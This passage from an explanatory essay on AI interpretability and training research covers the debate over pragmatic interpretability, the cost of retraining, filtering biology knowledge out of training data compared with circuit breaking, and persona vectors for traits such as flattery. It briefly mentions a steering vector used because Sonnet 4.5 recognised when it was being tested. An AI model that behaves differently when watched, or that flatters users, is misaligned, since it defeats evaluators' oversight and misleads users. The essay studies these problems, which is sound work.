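Joshi and colleagues use similar failures to argue against the pragmatic view. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. A sparse probe can do well on its training distribution without finding a feature that generalises. The DeepMind team acknowledge this danger and recommend testing on other distributions, so the two groups disagree partly about whether to work out the conditions for success in advance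 or find them by experiment.

The pragmatic view doesn't exclude research on training, either. The DeepMind team accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if the phenomenon matters for safety, and they would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient, if it demonstrably worked. But they are wary of toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalise, and want a strong reason to study them. Most of the detailed evidence about how circuits form comes from these models.

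They also recommend stopping after a few weeks to check whether a line of research has led anywhere. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. The team think this may be true of some basic science and agree that part of the field should pursue such work, but they expect too many researchers to choose it because it is enjoyable.

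The pragmatic argument is convincing for anyone who needs to test or control a particular model soon. The steering vector made the tests of Sonnet 4.5 more informative, but it didn't show what in training had made the model better at recognising tests, or whether its successor would need the same correction. Developers can do without that information if the correction is easy to repeat and reliable. They need it if they want to prevent the problem, or if a future model has the problem in a hidden form that the correction doesn't fix.

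### What researchers can do at scale

Outside researchers can follow a model's training only if someone has published the checkpoints, and to connect the changes to particular texts they also need the data. Both are public for the Pythia models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) added a set of models with the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of them with intermediate checkpoints. Leading laboratories don't normally release such material for their commercial models, so outsiders can't repeat any analysis a laboratory does of its own records. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none has given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

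Retraining is expensive but possible at moderate scale. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,632 processor-hours on H100 graphics processors, or about five days on 128 of them. The computing contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. The 59 runs mentioned above would take over 900,000 processor-hours for a model of this size.

The computation needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with ten times as many of each would therefore need about a hundred times the computation, or 1.6 million processor hours for one run at the same efficiency.

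Large models also go through several stages of training. After pretraining on general text, developers often add a shorter stage with more specialised material, then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Biderman and colleagues point out that each stage could strengthen, preserve or weaken a bias from the one before. A researcher who sees a behaviour in the final model may therefore have to test several stages, alone and in combination. Two versions of each of three stages make eight combinations.

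Forking a run, or restarting it from a saved checkpoint, reduces the computing needed to study later stages. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for the specialised stage. Repeating only the second stage would take about one eleventh of the computing for both, or roughly 1,400 processor hours. But this couldn't show what would have happened if the pretraining data had been different.

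### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would lack potentially dangerous biological knowledge if they removed text about it before training. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised keywords, then optionally used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. The strong filter used only the keywords and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the specialised stage. The weak filter was the same in pretraining but added the classifier in the specialised stage, where it removed 4.96%. All models trained on the same number of tokens.

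The researchers measured the knowledge with four-option questions. In one test the model saw all the options together, and in the other the researchers scored the probability of each answer separately. The figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25% on either test of the filtered subject.

| Filter | Filtered subject, options shown | Filtered subject, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
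| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |

Filtering brought the second score down to about chance and left general ability largely intact. The first score stayed higher, perhaps because models can use clues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test, and the researchers had tried to remove questions that were easy to guess.

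Two more combinations of the filters gave similar results, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, the weak filter's higher general score comes almost entirely from one test, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. We can't tell from single runs whether filtering caused it.

The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own activations on harmful text. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary questions. But after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. So two models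 can fail the same questions for different reasons, one because it never learned the answers and the other because something suppresses them.

This is good evidence for the fifth claim, that changing the data would prevent the knowledge from forming. It also explains the knowledge's origin in a broad sense, by tracing it to a small part of the training text. But it doesn't explain how training turned that text into a representation, or why the representation took the form it did. O'Brien and colleagues leave the mechanisms behind their models' ignorance to future work, and offer the models for studying them.

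The filtered models lacked the removed information but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering also seems less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge. If so, removing the most obvious examples of a tendency may have little effect, much as the month circle still appeared without the direct associations between months.

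Even with full control of the data, the researchers couldn't reliably predict what a change would do. They expected that adding false documents about the subject would reduce the model's knowledge more than filtering did, but these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because they made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattering the user. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues find one by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't:

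v = average h(with trait) − average h(without trait)

They used these vectors to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. They found that changes in a trait correlated strongly with movement along its vector. They could also estimate the change before fine-tuning by measuring how much further along v the dataset's answers lay than the model's own answers to the same prompts.

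To limit a change, they added the unwanted vector to the activations during fine-tuning and took it away afterwards. This sounds backwards, but a simple example shows how it can work. Let p be the model's position along v, starting at 0, and suppose the dataset favours a position of 3. With an added amount c, the loss is

½(p + c − 3)²

Without the addition, training moves p to 3. With c = 3, the loss is already zero, so training doesn't change p, and p is still 0 when the researcher removes the addition. A real network also learns things from the dataset that the developer wants it to learn, and the added vector may interfere with some of them.

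Persona vectors make two of the abilities that Biderman and colleagues ask for practical, prediction and intervention. They also partly explain why a given dataset changes a trait, since the dataset's answers differ from the model's own along the persona vector v. They do not explain why v exists, because researchers extract it from an already trained model.
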